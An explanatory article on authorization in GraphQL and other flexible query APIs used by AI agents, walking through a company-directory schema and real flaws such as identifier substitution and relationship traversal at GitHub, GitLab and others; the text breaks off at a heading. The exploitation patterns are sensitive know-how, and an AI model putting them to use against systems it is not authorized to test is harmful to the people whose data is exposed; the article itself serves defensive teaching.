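# Authorization in GraphQL and other flexible query APIs used by AI agents

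## How a flexible query API answers a request

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. Most APIs fix in advance what each request returns, but a flexible query API lets the caller specify which records, fields and relationships to return. The best known is GraphQL, which Facebook created in 2012. Work on an open standard began in 2015, and the GraphQL Foundation has backed GraphQL's development since 2019. GitHub, Shopify and Yelp all offer GraphQL APIs to outside programmers. The latest edition of the specification came out in September 2025, the first since October 2021. *Announcing the September 2025 Edition of the GraphQL Specification* (Byron, 2025) recommended several of its additions as useful to AI assistants and autonomous agents.

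Authorization is the decision about whether a caller may take a given action. In a flexible query API, allowing a caller to send a request leaves most of that decision open, because the same address serves both harmless and confidential data.

### The company directory

GraphQL developers describe what an API offers in a schema, a typed list of every object, field and operation. This one describes a small company directory:

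```graphql
type Query {
  me: Employee
  employee(id: ID!): Employee
  project(id: ID!): Project
}

type Employee {
  name: String
  email: String
  salary: Int
  manager: Employee
  reports: [Employee]
  projects: [Project]
}

type Project {
  name: String
  members: [Employee]
  documents: [Document]
}

type Document {
  title: String
  body: String
  author: Employee
}
```

The kind of value each field returns is written after the colon, and square brackets mean a list. The `id` in parentheses is an argument, a value the caller passes to a field, and the exclamation mark means it is required. Every read begins at a root field, and the `Query` type holds these fields. `me` returns the record of whoever is making the request, while `employee` and `project` fetch a record by its identifier. Some fields return plain values, which GraphQL calls scalars. Others return further records, so a query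 can go from an employee to a project, then to the project's members, and then to the members' managers. A chain of fields starting at the root is called a path, and most data in the directory can be reached by several paths.

Real schemas are much bigger than this one, which has four object types. In *An Empirical Study of GraphQL Schemas*, Wittern, Cha and colleagues (2019) found a median of 60 object types across 16 commercial schemas.

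Ana is an engineer at this company. She may read her colleagues' names, her own salary but no one else's, and the documents of only the projects she belongs to. The schema above doesn't express these rules. It records that an employee has a salary and that the salary is a whole number, but code elsewhere must enforce who may read it.

In REST, the usual style for web APIs, the directory would have separate routes for employees and projects. A request to `GET /employees/17` returns one employee, with the fields the developers chose when they wrote the route. If they left out the salary, no caller gets it. Apollo GraphQL (2017), a company that makes GraphQL software, explained that the address called in REST is the object's identity, whereas GraphQL separates an object's identity from how a caller fetches it. The same record can therefore come back through many queries and with different sets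 of fields. A GraphQL server usually has just one address, `/graphql`, as the GraphQL Foundation's *Serving over HTTP* explains. Ana's request for the name of her manager, Ben, goes there, and a request for Ben's salary would go to the same address and differ only in the text of the query.

### Three kinds of check

A server must verify that the caller is Ana (authentication) before it can decide what she may read (authorization). The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for developers, stresses this distinction because a logged-in user is often not allowed to do everything the system can technically do. Types of authorization differ in what the decision is about.

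| Check | What it decides | Example in the directory | OWASP's name for its absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-level | Whether this caller may use this operation at all | May Ana use an operation that changes salaries? | Broken function level authorization |
| Object-level | Whether this caller may perform this action on this particular record | May Ana read this document? | Broken object level authorization |
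| Field-level | Whether this caller may read or set this property of a record | May Ana read `salary` on Ben's record? | Broken object property level authorization |

All three failures are on OWASP's 2023 list of the ten main API security risks, and the object-level failure ranks first. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, attributes it to code that checks access to the function but not to the object. According to ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10*, servers are prone to this because they often rely on identifiers sent by the client to decide which objects to open. The field-level entry covers both reading and writing. OWASP created it by merging two older categories, excessive data exposure and mass assignment (callers setting properties they should not control), because both resulted from the same missing validation, according to Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks*.

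Enforcing Ana's rules requires both object-level and field-level checks. She may read Ben's name but not his salary, so the object-level check must allow access to his record and the field-level check must then block the salary field. On her own record, she may read that field. A rule based only on the field, or only on the record, would get one of these cases wrong.

### One query, from arrival to reply

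Suppose Ana wants to see her salary, her manager's name, and the documents of her project Atlas with their authors. She has permission for all of it. Her query might look like this:

```graphql
query Overview($project: ID!, $withBody: Boolean!) {
  me {
    salary
    manager { ...Card }
  }
  atlas: project(id: $project) {
    documents {
      title
      body @include(if: $withBody)
      author { ...Card }
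    }
  }
}

fragment Card on Employee {
  name
}
```

The names with dollar signs are variables, whose values are sent alongside the query. `$project` is `"p7"` and `$withBody` is `false`. The word `atlas` before the colon is an alias, a label Ana chose for the result. Aliases let one query call the same field several times with different arguments and keep the results separate. `Card` is a fragment, a reusable group of fields, and the three dots insert it. `@include` is a directive, an annotation that can change how the server treats the part of the query it marks. The server leaves out `body` unless `$withBody` is true.

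The request first passes through middleware, code that runs before the main application. The middleware typically reads a token, which proves who is calling, from the request's header, as GraphQL.js' *Using Express Middleware* describes. Ana's identity then goes into the context, an object that every later step can read. The GraphQL Foundation's *Authorization* places authentication at this point, before GraphQL execution starts. The server decides later whether Ana may see the fields she requested.

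Next the server parses the query's text into a tree and validates the tree against the schema. It checks, for example, that `Employee` has a field called `salary`, that `project` takes an `id`, and that `Card` fits the type of record where Ana has used it. If a field is misspelt, the server stops here and returns an error with no data. Validation does not depend on who is asking, so Ana's query would still have been valid if she had also asked for Ben's salary. The specification even lets a server skip validation for a request identical to one it has validated before.

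Then execution begins. A resolver is the server function that produces the value of one field, and GraphQL Foundation documentation compares each field to a function that takes the previous object and returns the next value. The server starts at the root fields and hands each result down to the resolvers below:

```text
Query.me                        -> Ana's record
  Employee.salary (Ana)         -> 72000
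  Employee.manager (Ana)        -> Ben's record
    Employee.name (Ben)         -> "Ben"
Query.project (id: "p7")        -> the Atlas record
  Project.documents (Atlas)     -> two documents
    for each document:
      Document.title            -> its title
      Document.author           -> an employee's record
        Employee.name           -> the author's name
```

With two documents, one request leads to twelve resolver calls. The server doesn't call a resolver for `body` because it applies `@include` while collecting the fields to run. Each branch stops when it reaches a scalar.

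The GraphQL Foundation specification prescribes the same three steps for every field: convert the arguments to their declared types, call the resolver, and fit the result to the field's type. None of these steps checks permissions. If Ana must not see a value, the resolver or the code beneath it has to withhold it, but often nobody has written a resolver. In that case GraphQL.js, the reference implementation in JavaScript, looks on the parent record for a property with the field's name and returns whatever is there, according to its *Anatomy of a Resolver*. So a developer who loads whole employee rows from the database and adds `salary` to the schema exposes the salaries with no further code, unless a check somewhere else prevents this.

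The reply has the shape of the query:

```json
{
  "data": {
    "me": { "salary": 72000, "manager": { "name": "Ben" } },
    "atlas": {
      "documents": [
        { "title": "Launch plan", "author": { "name": "Chloe" } },
        { "title": "Test results", "author": { "name": "Ben" } }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

If Ana had also asked for Ben's salary and the resolver had refused with an error, she would still have received the rest of the reply. GraphQL puts `null` where a resolver fails, adds an entry giving the position to a list called `errors`, and continues with the neighbouring fields. A resolver can also return `null` without raising an error, in which case Ana can't tell a withheld salary from a missing one. If the developers had declared `salary` as `Int!`, meaning never null, the `null` would replace the whole employee record, and if that position could not be null either, the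 `null` would move up another level. One refused field could blank out most of a reply this way, which is a good reason to leave fields nullable where a refusal is likely, as the directory does.

### Writing data and reading the schema

The requests so far only read data. To write data, a client sends a mutation, whose fields belong to a separate root type, `Mutation`. The directory accepts no writes because it has no such type. If the company added one with a field `updateEmployee` that takes the new values as arguments, the field-level check would have to cover setting fields as well as reading them. For example, the company might let Ana correct her own email address but not raise her own salary. The specification defines a mutation as a write followed by a fetch, so if `updateEmployee` returns an `Employee`, the caller can also request that employee's managers and projects, just as in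 a query. GraphQL also has subscriptions, which stay open and run the selected fields again each time an event occurs.

Introspection is a query about the schema. Two built-in root fields, `__schema` and `__type`, return the API's types, fields and arguments, along with any descriptions the developers wrote. Wittern and colleagues collected the commercial schemas in their study through introspection. A language model can do the same with an unfamiliar API and learn in one request that, for example, employee records include a salary field. Whether it can read the salary amounts depends on the API's authorization checks.

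### Other interfaces that give the caller the same choice

OData, a standard for web APIs that began at Microsoft, gives each collection of records an address, as REST does, and also lets callers add `$select` to choose fields, `$expand` to bring in related records and `$filter` to pick rows. Tools such as PostgREST and Hasura generate an API from the tables of a database, and the caller can again choose columns and follow relationships. A tool that accepts SQL, the standard language of relational databases, allows even more, because the caller can join and aggregate any tables that the database account can read. These interfaces differ in their syntax and in where an authorization check would go, but in all of them the developers who publish the interface do not know beforehand which combination of data a caller will request.

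### Agents, tool servers and two kinds of tool

An agent is a language model that chooses and makes tool calls to carry out a task. A tool server is a program that offers it those tools, commonly over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which its *Specification* (2025) describes as an open protocol for connecting language-model applications with outside data and tools. The application Ana uses, called the host, runs a separate client for each server it connects to. MCP is designed so that the host keeps the full conversation and each server receives only the context it needs. A tool server therefore has to evaluate a call largely from its contents and the credentials sent with it. Each tool has a name, a description and an input schema. MCP's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own initiative, but it recommends that a human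 always be able to refuse a call.

The tool determines how much the agent can decide. A fixed-operation tool runs one query that a developer wrote in advance, and the agent chooses only the variables. If Ana's `Overview` query were made into such a tool, the agent would supply `$project` and `$withBody` but could not add `salary` to the fragment. It could still supply the identifier of a project Ana does not belong to. An open query tool runs whatever query the agent writes. The Model Context Protocol has an example called `execute_sql`, which takes a region and the text of an SQL query.

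Agents already write nearly 20% of the monthly interactive queries at Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, according to Austin Parker's statement in the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the July 2026 revision. Under that revision, calls over HTTP carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway in front of the server can authorize them without opening the body. The name identifies the query if the tool runs a fixed operation, but calls to an open query tool carry the same header whether the agent is asking for Ben's name or his salary.

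## Why permission to call the endpoint does not settle what may be read

An endpoint-level check is a decision the server makes once per request, based on the caller's identity, the address called and sometimes the type of operation (a query or a mutation). REST servers often begin with one. For example, the documentation of GraphQL Ruby, a library for building GraphQL servers, describes a blog whose server checks that the user may create posts before running the code that creates one. The GraphQL version of the example has question marks in place of the permission's name, because the permission a request needs depends on the text of the query.

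### The argument step by step

1. An endpoint-level check uses only the caller's identity, the address and perhaps the operation type.
2. Such a check is enough only if those facts fix everything about the data and actions involved that matters to the access rules.
3. In a flexible query API, the body of the request fixes the data and actions instead.
4. So the server must decide about each object and field that the request reaches.

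Step 1 is a definition. Step 2 follows from Ana's requests for Ben's name and for his salary, which differ only in the text of the query. A check that never reads that text must either allow both requests or refuse both. The company's rules permit the first and forbid the second, so the check will be wrong about one of them.

Step 2 allows for APIs where an endpoint-level check is enough. If an API serves only public data, or if everyone on a small team may read everything, the authorization result is the same whatever the request body contains. An endpoint-level check is no longer enough for the company directory once it holds a salary.

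GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers both a REST API and a GraphQL API, so its documentation helps illustrate step 3. According to GitHub's *Forming calls with GraphQL*, the scopes (named permissions carried by an access token) or other permissions a caller needs depend on the data requested. In REST, the address alone determines much of what a caller needs. GitHub (2023) added a header to its REST replies that lists the permissions each route requires, sometimes with several acceptable sets. For GraphQL, GitHub tells developers to test their apps with the queries they want to make. A single list for the GraphQL address would be of little use because it would have to include nearly every permission.

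Step 4 can also be written compactly. Let `c` be the caller, `R` the request and `D` the data when the request arrives. `T(R, D)` is the set of all triples `(a, o, f)` where the server performs action `a` on field `f` of object `o` while answering.

```text
answer R in full only if
    policy(c, a, o, f) = allow
    for every (a, o, f) in T(R, D)
```

Ana's `Overview` query has twelve entries in this set, one for each resolver call. If the policy denies some of them, the server can reject the whole request or return the permitted values with `null` for the others.

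`T` depends on the data as well as on the request. Ben's name isn't in the query `me { manager { salary } }`. The server identifies him as the manager when it runs the `manager` resolver, and if Ana moves to another team, the same query will reach someone else's record. Sometimes the record's type is also unknown beforehand. A schema can declare that a field returns an interface or a union, meaning one of several object types, and under the GraphQL specification the server determines which type it is only after fetching the value. If the directory had a `search` field that returned both employees and documents, nobody could tell from the query which the search would read.

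Authorization checks need to cover the caller and the action as carefully as the object and the field. When an app acts for a person, GitHub requires both to have the permission, so an app with write access can still only read if its user can only read. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-3582* describes a flaw in GitHub Enterprise Server, the self-hosted edition, that let the REST search return issues and code changes from private projects to tokens without the required scope. The people using the tokens did have access to those projects, so checking only the person's permissions would not have caught the problem. NVD's *CVE-2026-1999*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, describes a flaw in the same product that concerned the action. In some circumstances, an attacker could merge their own pull request, thereby accepting a change to someone else's code that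 they should only have been able to propose.

### Counting the paths to a salary

A developer might hope to protect the sensitive data by finding and guarding every path to it. The directory is small enough that these paths can be counted.

Let `e`, `p` and `d` be the numbers of paths that end at an `Employee`, a `Project` and a `Document`. Before the query follows any relationship, there are two paths to an employee (`me` and `employee`), one to a project and none to a document. From an employee, `manager` and `reports` each lead to another employee, and `projects` leads to a project. From a project, `members` leads to an employee and `documents` to a document. From a document, `author` leads back to an employee. So each further step gives:

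```text
e' = 2e + p + d
p' = e
d' = p
```

| Relationship steps after the root field | Paths to an employee | Paths to a project | Paths to a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 33 | 13 | 5 |

Every employee record has one `salary` field, so there are as many paths to a salary as to an employee. There are 53 paths of up to three steps. Each further step multiplies the total by about 2.5, and there are 37,751 paths of up to ten steps.

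Guarding only the `employee` root field does almost nothing to protect salaries. Suppose the check lets Ana fetch only her own record by identifier. Of the 53 paths, 32 begin at `me` or `project`, so the check never runs on them. The other 21 begin at `employee`. One of these ends at Ana's own salary, which she may read anyway, and the remaining 20 continue from her record through `manager`, `reports` or `projects` and can end at someone else's salary.

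GraphQL Ruby's documentation warns that a check written into one field may not apply when a query reaches the same type by another path. Invicti's *GraphQL security testing checklist* (2026), from a company that sells security-testing software, gives a similar example in which the resolver for a user enforces access but the resolver for that user's payment methods does not. A small tool listed in Ecosyste.ms' *graphql-path-enum* prints the different ways to reach a given type in a schema.

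If the types in a schema form a loop, as employees and their managers do here, the schema does not limit the length of a path. Wittern and colleagues looked for loops that pass through lists, because these can make replies enormous, and found them in 14 of 16 commercial schemas and 38.3% of 8,399 open-source ones. Those figures date from 2019, but such loops are unlikely to have become rare because they come from ordinary relationships. A server can cap query depth, which is sensible for other reasons, but a cap of three steps would still allow all 53 paths to a salary.

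All 53 paths end at the same resolver, though. When the server calls the `salary` resolver, it passes in the employee record and the context with Ana's identity, which is enough to apply the policy whichever path the query took. One check in the resolver, or in code beneath it that every path uses, covers the 53 paths and the 37,751.

Even a complete list of paths would not be a list of permissions, because one path can lead to both permitted and forbidden data:

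```graphql
query {
  me { manager { reports { salary } } }
}
```

Ben's reports include Ana and several of her colleagues. The correct reply contains one salary, hers, and a `null` for everyone else.

### GitHub's two APIs in 2020

A rule enforced in one API can be missing from another. *Github Data Exposure and Accessing Blocked Data using GraphQL Security Design Flaw* (Yazdipour, 2020) described a case at GitHub, which at the time disabled some repositories (stores of a project's files) because an organization had stopped paying or because of US sanctions. GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) confirmed that users in sanctioned countries could not access private repositories, although they could regain access to a restricted repository by making it public.

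Yazdipour found that the REST API refused requests for a disabled repository while the GraphQL API returned its contents. The requester was the repository's own user, had valid credentials, and would have had access before the block. The repository's status had changed, and permission to call the GraphQL endpoint was unrelated to that status.

Yazdipour inferred from the replies, without access to GitHub's code, that the GraphQL service bypassed a layer of security checks that stood between the REST service and the database. This fits a problem that the GraphQL Foundation warns about. If developers write the same rule separately for each entry point and the copies come to differ, users can see different data depending on which API they use. Yazdipour suggested enforcing the rules in the database or in a central layer beneath both APIs.

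GitHub has since brought the access rules of its REST and GraphQL APIs closer together. In October 2022 it introduced fine-grained personal access tokens, whose permissions a user can choose individually, but at first they worked only with REST (GitHub, 2022). In April 2023 it extended them to GraphQL, again requiring the token's resource owner to match the owner of the data (GitHub, 2023). It also let apps acting for a user read public resources through GraphQL by default, as they already could through REST. Neither change concerned disabled repositories, so they don't show how GitHub dealt with Yazdipour's finding.

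The mismatches continued after 2020. Intruder's *CVE-2022-23739* describes a flaw in GitHub Enterprise Server, since fixed, that let an app use GraphQL to read and change most of an organization's resources outside its repositories, regardless of the app's permissions. The sanctions block now affects fewer people. GitHub has a US license to serve developers in Iran and has announced that it restored private and paid features in Syria, but it still suspends private repositories in Crimea and the separatist areas of Donetsk and Luhansk.

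### Objections

REST APIs can have the same problem. `GET /employees/17` fixes the action and the fields, but the caller still chooses which employee to request. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9132* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw of this kind in GitHub Enterprise Server. An endpoint that summarized the differences between two versions of some code accepted a comparison with another repository and displayed the result without checking that the user could view that repository. If a REST API also supports OData's `$select` and `$expand`, the caller chooses the fields and related records too.

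In any interface, the less an endpoint's address specifies the data, the less permission to call that endpoint settles what may be read. An ordinary REST route usually leaves open which object the caller wants. Its developers can read the code for that route to see what to check, and although they can still forget a check, they have fewer places to forget one than GraphQL developers do. GraphQL leaves open the objects, the fields and the relationships between them, so there is no comparable list of routes to go through.

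A gateway, a server that inspects requests before they reach the API, can parse the GraphQL query in the request body and use the schema and variables to work out which fields it selects. This would be enough if the company's rule were that engineers may never read `salary`, because the answer would be the same for every employee. But Ana's rule depends on whose salary it is. For the query about Ben's reports, the gateway can tell that the caller wants the `salary` field of some employees, but it can't tell which employees without the records themselves. It can either refuse the query, which denies Ana a figure she has a right to see, or let it through and leave the decision to the server.

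The same limit exists inside the server. *GraphQL Authorization*, the internal guidance of GitLab, another code-hosting company, explains that GitLab's field checks run before the resolver, so they can examine the parent object but not the result. An issue (a bug report or task) on GitLab can be confidential whatever its project's access level. Permission to view the project therefore doesn't establish permission to view its issues, and GitLab tells its developers not to rely on a field check in this case. A gateway can check even less, since it usually doesn't have the parent object either.

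A more promising idea is for the server to accept only queries that its developers approved in advance. The name of the query then determines the action, the fields and the relationships, much as a REST address does. But, as with REST, the company still has to check access to the data requested. An approved version of `Overview` still takes a project identifier from the caller, so someone has to check that Ana belongs to that project. A query with no variables can need checks too, as the one about Ben's reports does.

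A company whose own app is the only client loses little by allowing only a fixed list of queries, because its developers write all the queries anyway. Outside programmers lose much more, because someone at the company has to approve each new combination of data before they can request it. GitHub's *About the GraphQL API* gives flexibility for these programmers as the reason for choosing GraphQL, because they can define precisely the data they want and replace several REST requests with one call.

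Authorizing every object may seem slow. GitLab's guidance gives the example of a query for ten discussions with ten notes each, where the first note in each discussion has one emoji. The server authorizes the discussions twice (the second time from a cache), then the hundred notes, then the ten emoji, which makes 130 authorization calls. GitLab can cut this to ten, because anyone who may read a discussion may read all its notes and their emoji. This still satisfies the formula, which requires the policy to allow every object, because one decision can cover many objects if the policy treats them alike. But GitLab's setting for skipping the repeated checks also applies to all the fields nested below, so a developer who later adds a stricter rule for some notes has to remember that those notes are no longer checked.

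## Object-level checks and how they fail

An object-level check has three inputs: the caller's identity, which the server takes from a session or token it has verified, the action the server is about to perform, and the record itself. Developers often use one of two cheaper checks in its place. In the notation of the previous section, leaving out the field:

```text
role check:    policy(role of c, a)
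parent check:  policy(c, a, parent of o)
object check:  policy(c, a, o)
```

A role check depends only on the caller's job or the scopes in their token, so it gives the same answer for every record. A parent check depends on the record the query came through, such as the project that a document belongs to. Suppose the company has a second project, Borealis, which Ana doesn't work on. Suppose also that it has restricted one Atlas document, a restructuring plan, to managers. The checks now disagree:

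| Ana requests | Role check: may engineers read documents? | Parent check: is Ana on the project? | Object check: may Ana read this document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The launch plan in Atlas | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| The restructuring plan in Atlas | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| A document in Borealis | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |

*How Fine Grained Authorization Solves Broken Object Access Level Authorization*, published by Auth0, which sells authorization software, gives an example of a bank API where a role check is not enough. The code verifies the caller's token, confirms that it has the scope `read:account`, and returns whichever account the caller named, so a customer who enters a friend's account number gets the friend's data. Requiring the caller to be the account's owner would stop this, but it would also refuse a joint owner or an employee at the customer's branch. The right rule depends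 on the business, which is partly why CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a joint warning from US and Australian security agencies, concludes that no simple library can prevent such flaws.

GitHub's *GHSA-GJ2P-P9M4-C8GW* (2026) describes a role check of this kind on users' addresses in Craft CMS, a system for managing websites. A site's owner can limit a Craft API token to certain groups of users, but before returning addresses, the server checked only whether the token could read any group. If it could, the server returned every address in the system. In the reporter's test, a token that could see five users received ten addresses, including those of executives outside its group. Craft's resolvers for other record types did filter by group, so its developers knew the rule but omitted it for addresses.

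Some services check little more than whether the caller has logged in. UStrive, a nonprofit that pairs students with mentors, had a GraphQL endpoint that let any logged-in user read other users' private data. Apostol reported in *UStrive Mentorship Platform Security Breach Exposes Sensitive User Data, Including Children* that the flaw potentially affected at least 238,000 records. CERT/CC's *Adalo Database API Enables Cross-App User Data Extraction via Over-Fetching* (2026) describes a similar flaw in Adalo, a service for building apps without code. A logged-in user could retrieve user records from any of more than a million apps, and the apps' developers could do nothing about it.

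### Taking the caller's identity from the request

The directory's `me` field needs no arguments because the server identifies the caller from the session. If the developers had instead written `profile(email: String!)` and had the company's app fill in the user's own address, the app would work in testing because it would send only the right address. But Ana could send a request without the app and put Ben's address in it.

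The leasing portal of Beam Living, a New York apartment manager owned by the investment firm Blackstone, had this flaw. In *How a Blackstone real estate company exposed Social Security numbers*, Schapiro (2026), who runs a security company, describes noticing it while applying for a lease. The portal's profile page sent a GraphQL query that identified the applicant by email address. When Schapiro substituted the email address of a friend who had also used the portal, the server returned the last four digits of the friend's Social Security number, along with a date of birth, home address, IP address and phone number.

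Five of the company's communities, including StuyTown and Peter Cooper Village, shared the portal. Schapiro concluded that anyone who knew an applicant's email address could read that person's record if it was still in the system. This conclusion is based on one friend's record, but it is reasonable because the query required only an email address.

Schapiro wrote to Beam Living on June 14, 2026, and again two days later, but got no reply to either message. On June 24 a leasing agent said the report had gone to a team for investigation. Schapiro warned on July 1 and July 8 that the data was still exposed. After a phone call on July 9, the flaw was gone, 25 days after the first email. By Schapiro's account, the company said it had checked and found no issue.

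A permission check can also fail because it trusts an identity supplied by the caller. Praetorian's *Exploiting Broken Authentication Control In GraphQL* describes a financial application whose server checked for the administrator role but read the username from the request. When the security firm's testers replaced their own username with an administrator's, the server checked the administrator's role instead of theirs and let them into the admin panel.

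*API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* advises developers to use identifiers stored in the session instead of those the client sends. This works for Ana's own profile but not for `project(id: ID!)`, because the session doesn't contain the ID of the project she wants to open. The server has to accept that ID from her and check whether she has permission to access the project.

### Checking the root field but not the relationship

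Suppose the `project` resolver refuses Ana when she requests Borealis by its identifier. Her manager Ben works on Borealis, so she can also try this:

```graphql
query {
  me { manager { projects { name documents { title } } } }
}
```

If the `projects` resolver loads all of Ben's projects, Ana gets the titles of the Borealis documents because the check in `project`, though correct, never runs.

Saleor, open-source software for online shops, had this flaw in 2022. According to Vulners' *Improper Authorization in saleor/saleor* (2022), staff with permission to manage customers but not orders could not query orders directly, but they could query a customer and get the full details of that customer's orders, including the products bought. Saleor could not simply block access to orders through customers, because its own interface showed these staff the number, date, status and total of a customer's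 recent orders. The reporter suggested restricting the more revealing fields, such as the list of products.

Security guides, which call records nodes and the relationships between them edges, differ somewhat on where the check should go. Bishop Fox's *Design Considerations for Secure GraphQL APIs* recommends checking at the node, because access to a list doesn't imply access to everything in it. OWASP's *GraphQL Cheat Sheet* recommends checking both nodes and edges. The node check matters most because it runs no matter how the query reached the record. An edge can still need its own rule, because the connection between two records can be secret when the records are not. For example, the company might let everyone see Ben's name and the name Borealis, but not that Ben works on it. GitLab's system supports such rules by adding the checks together, so a caller who wants to see an issue's author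 may need one permission on the issue and another on the author.

One mistake is to filter a relationship but leave open a root field that returns the same objects. Escape's programming lesson *Implement Object-Level Authorization* gives the example of a server that lists only each user's published posts. The posts are numbered consecutively and number 2 is missing from the list, but requesting post 2 directly returns the unpublished draft.

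Developers can create such a root field unintentionally. Some GraphQL schemas have a field called `node`, which fetches a record of any type by its identifier, and OWASP warns that it may give access to objects that nobody meant to expose directly. The company directory has no root field for documents, so a query can reach them only through a project. If the company added `node`, Ana could request a document by its identifier, bypassing any rule the developers had put in `Project.documents`.

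### Letting the parent's permission cover its children

A public GitLab project can contain confidential issues, such as a report of an unfixed security flaw. A check on the field that leads from a project to its issues can examine only the project. Everyone may view a public project, so everyone would pass the check, and the server would return the confidential report along with the other issues.

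GitLab needs to check each issue separately because this list mixes confidential issues with ordinary ones that a stranger may read. A check on the parent project, however strict, gives one answer for the whole list, so it either exposes the confidential issues or hides the ordinary ones. GitLab's developers can instead attach a rule to the issue type. The server then applies the rule to every issue it has loaded and removes those that fail.

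Parent checks still save time, and GitLab recommends them where access to the children exactly matches access to the parent. The directory's original rule for documents meets this condition, because project membership alone determines access to all of a project's documents. A single membership check on `Project.documents` would have been correct until the company restricted the restructuring plan, when it would have become wrong without any change to the code.

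The parent check also has to test for the right permission. If the company lets all staff see the names of its projects, Ana will pass a check for permission to view Borealis even if she isn't allowed to read its documents. GitLab had a similar flaw in its compliance frameworks, which are sets of requirements and controls that an organization attaches to its projects. A GitLab project can be open to outsiders while its features, including the compliance pages, are open only to members. *Bypassed CVE-2025-5195* (weasterhacker, 2025) reports that the website refused to show an outsider the details of a framework on such a project, but a GraphQL query that started at the project and followed its relationships returned the framework's description, requirements and controls.

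As the report's title suggests, GitLab had already fixed a similar flaw. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-5195* (2025), published on June 12, describes how logged-in users could read arbitrary compliance frameworks. weasterhacker reported the remaining flaw on August 20, and GitLab (2025) released a fix for it, as CVE-2025-11247, on December 10. This flaw affected versions of GitLab's paid edition going back to 13.2.

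GitLab rated the severity at 4.3 out of 10. The official record, MITRE's *Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key in GitLab* (2025), listed no known exploitation when it appeared the next day. The harm was probably modest, since the query exposed internal policies rather than something like source code. But the case shows why fixing one path isn't enough, since the same records were still available through another.

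### Checking the wrong action

Suppose the company adds the mutation `updateEmployee` so that staff can correct their own email addresses. The developers already have a function that loads an employee and checks that the caller may view the record, and they reuse it:

```js
async function updateEmployee(_, { id, email }, { user }) {
  const employee = await loadEmployee(id);
  if (!can(user, "view", employee)) throw notFound();
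  return save(employee, { email });
}
```

The code takes the caller's identity from the session and checks the right record, but it checks for `"view"` permission when it should check for `"update"`. Ana may view Ben's record because she is allowed to read his name, so the code also lets her change his email address. The mistake is easy to overlook in a review because the function contains an object-level check.

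GraphQL Core Schema is an add-on for Drupal, a widely used system for running websites. It generates a GraphQL API for a site's content and accounts, and can also provide operations for logging in and managing passwords. Drupal's *GraphQL Core Schema* (2026), published on November 11, reports that a user who could view another user's account could change that account's password. Many sites let members view each other's profiles, and anyone who sets an account's password can usually log in with it.

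Drupal rated the flaw critical, with a score of 15 out of 25. An attacker needed only an ordinary account. Sites with default or common settings were vulnerable, though changing the settings could prevent an attack. Drupal knew of no public exploit code at the time. The flaw affected all versions before 1.0.29.

stack.watch's *GitLab EE Auth Bypass* (2026) describes another GitLab flaw with a similar result. Until a fix in July 2026, users with auditor-level access could modify records of compliance violations through GraphQL, which is a problem even if no outsider can see the records.

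Mutations often involve more than one record, and each record needs its own check. To move a document from the Atlas project to the Borealis project, Ana should need permission to remove it from Atlas and to add it to Borealis. OSV's *CVE-2025-5846* (2025) describes a GitLab mutation that attached compliance frameworks to projects. The mutation bypassed the permission checks on the framework, so users could attach unrelated frameworks. The severity score was low, at 2.7, partly because an attacker already needed high privileges.

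### Revealing hidden records through lists, counts and errors

A server can withhold every field of a record and still reveal that the record exists. Suppose Atlas has thirty documents and Ana requests the first ten. If the restructuring plan is among them and the server removes it after dividing the list into pages, she receives nine. Because more pages remain, she can infer that the server withheld something. GitLab filters in this order and warns developers that short pages can expose the presence of confidential records.

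GitLab's remedy is to load only the records the caller may view and to keep the later check as a safeguard. The database then fills each page with ten permitted documents. Any total has to come from the same filtered query as the list. If the company added a `documentCount` field that counted every row in the database, Ana would see a total of 30 and a list of 29.

Error messages can reveal the same thing. GitLab forbids its developers to use a GraphQL Ruby option that automatically turns an identifier in an argument into a record, and a rule in its code checker enforces the ban. The option produces one error if the record doesn't exist and a different one if the caller lacks permission, so an attacker could try identifiers and learn which are real. GitLab's own function returns the same error in both cases. The December 2025 release that fixed the compliance flaw also fixed a related mistake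 elsewhere in GitLab, where error messages let users discover the names of private projects.

A mutation's reply can reveal information that the mutation is designed to hide. WPGraphQL, which adds a GraphQL API to WordPress sites, has a mutation that sends a password reset email. It always reports success so that nobody can use it to find out who has an account. However, its reply also had an outdated `user` field, which revealed whether the account existed and returned profile data, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54768* (2026).

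If the API hides a document's existence, a colleague who follows a link to a document she should be able to read gets the same "not found" as for a deleted one, and she may not think to request access. A company might accept revealing that ordinary project documents exist and show a clear refusal instead, but it should not do this for a restructuring plan, whose existence is most of the secret.

### Sharing a cache between callers

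GraphQL servers often load the same record several times while answering one query. In the `Overview` query, for example, Ben appears both as Ana's manager and as the author of a document. OWASP recommends tools such as Facebook's DataLoader, which batch these loads and cache the results. Each request should have its own loader, because all callers share the cache of a loader created once at server startup.

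Suppose the shared loader also contains the object-level check. Ben, a manager, opens the restructuring plan. The loader checks his permission, fetches the document and stores it under its identifier. When Ana requests the same document, the loader finds it in memory and returns it without checking her permission. The flaw appears only if someone with permission has opened the document first, so a test that starts with an empty cache will pass.

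Servers also cache the decisions themselves, and there the outcome depends on what the server stores each decision under:

```text
document                  Ben's "allow" also serves Ana
caller, document          Ana's "allow" for view also serves update
caller, action, document  correct while the permissions stay the same
```

GitLab stores authorization decisions separately for each request, so one caller's decisions don't reach another. A stored decision can still become outdated within a single request. GraphQL runs the top-level fields of a mutation one after another, so a request could remove Ana from Atlas in its first field and return Atlas documents in its second. The server would have to discard its earlier decision about Ana's access before running the second field.

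### Why unguessable identifiers are not enough

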